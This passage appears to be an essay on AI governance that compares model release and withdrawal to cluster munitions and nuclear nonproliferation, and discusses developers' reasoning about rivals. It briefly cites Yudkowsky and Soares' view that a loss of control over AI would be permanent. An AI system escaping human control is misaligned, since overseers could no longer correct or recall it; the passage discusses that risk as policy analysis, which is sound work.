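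Some AI decisions are easy to reverse. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, much as regulators can ground an airliner. But it cannot recall a model that someone has stolen or that it has let the public download. Similarly, the country that dropped the unexploded bomblets in Laos cannot easily recover them. Unlike a bomblet, which stays where it landed, a model can be copied indefinitely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a loss of control to be permanent, and none of the historical cases involved a failure of that kind.

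Anthropic's reasoning about rivals not bound by a rule is closest to the Pentagon's in 2017, when the Pentagon kept its older cluster munitions partly because potential enemies had grown stronger. Russia's Burevestnik missile is another example of how one country's restraint does not bind another. But an army that gives up cluster munitions still spares civilians where it fights, whatever its enemies do, while an AI developer that stops cannot protect even its own customers from a catastrophe that a rival causes. Rivals can sometimes agree on a common limit. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that when countries agreed on rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, they adopted the measures they could all accept rather than the most foolproof ones.
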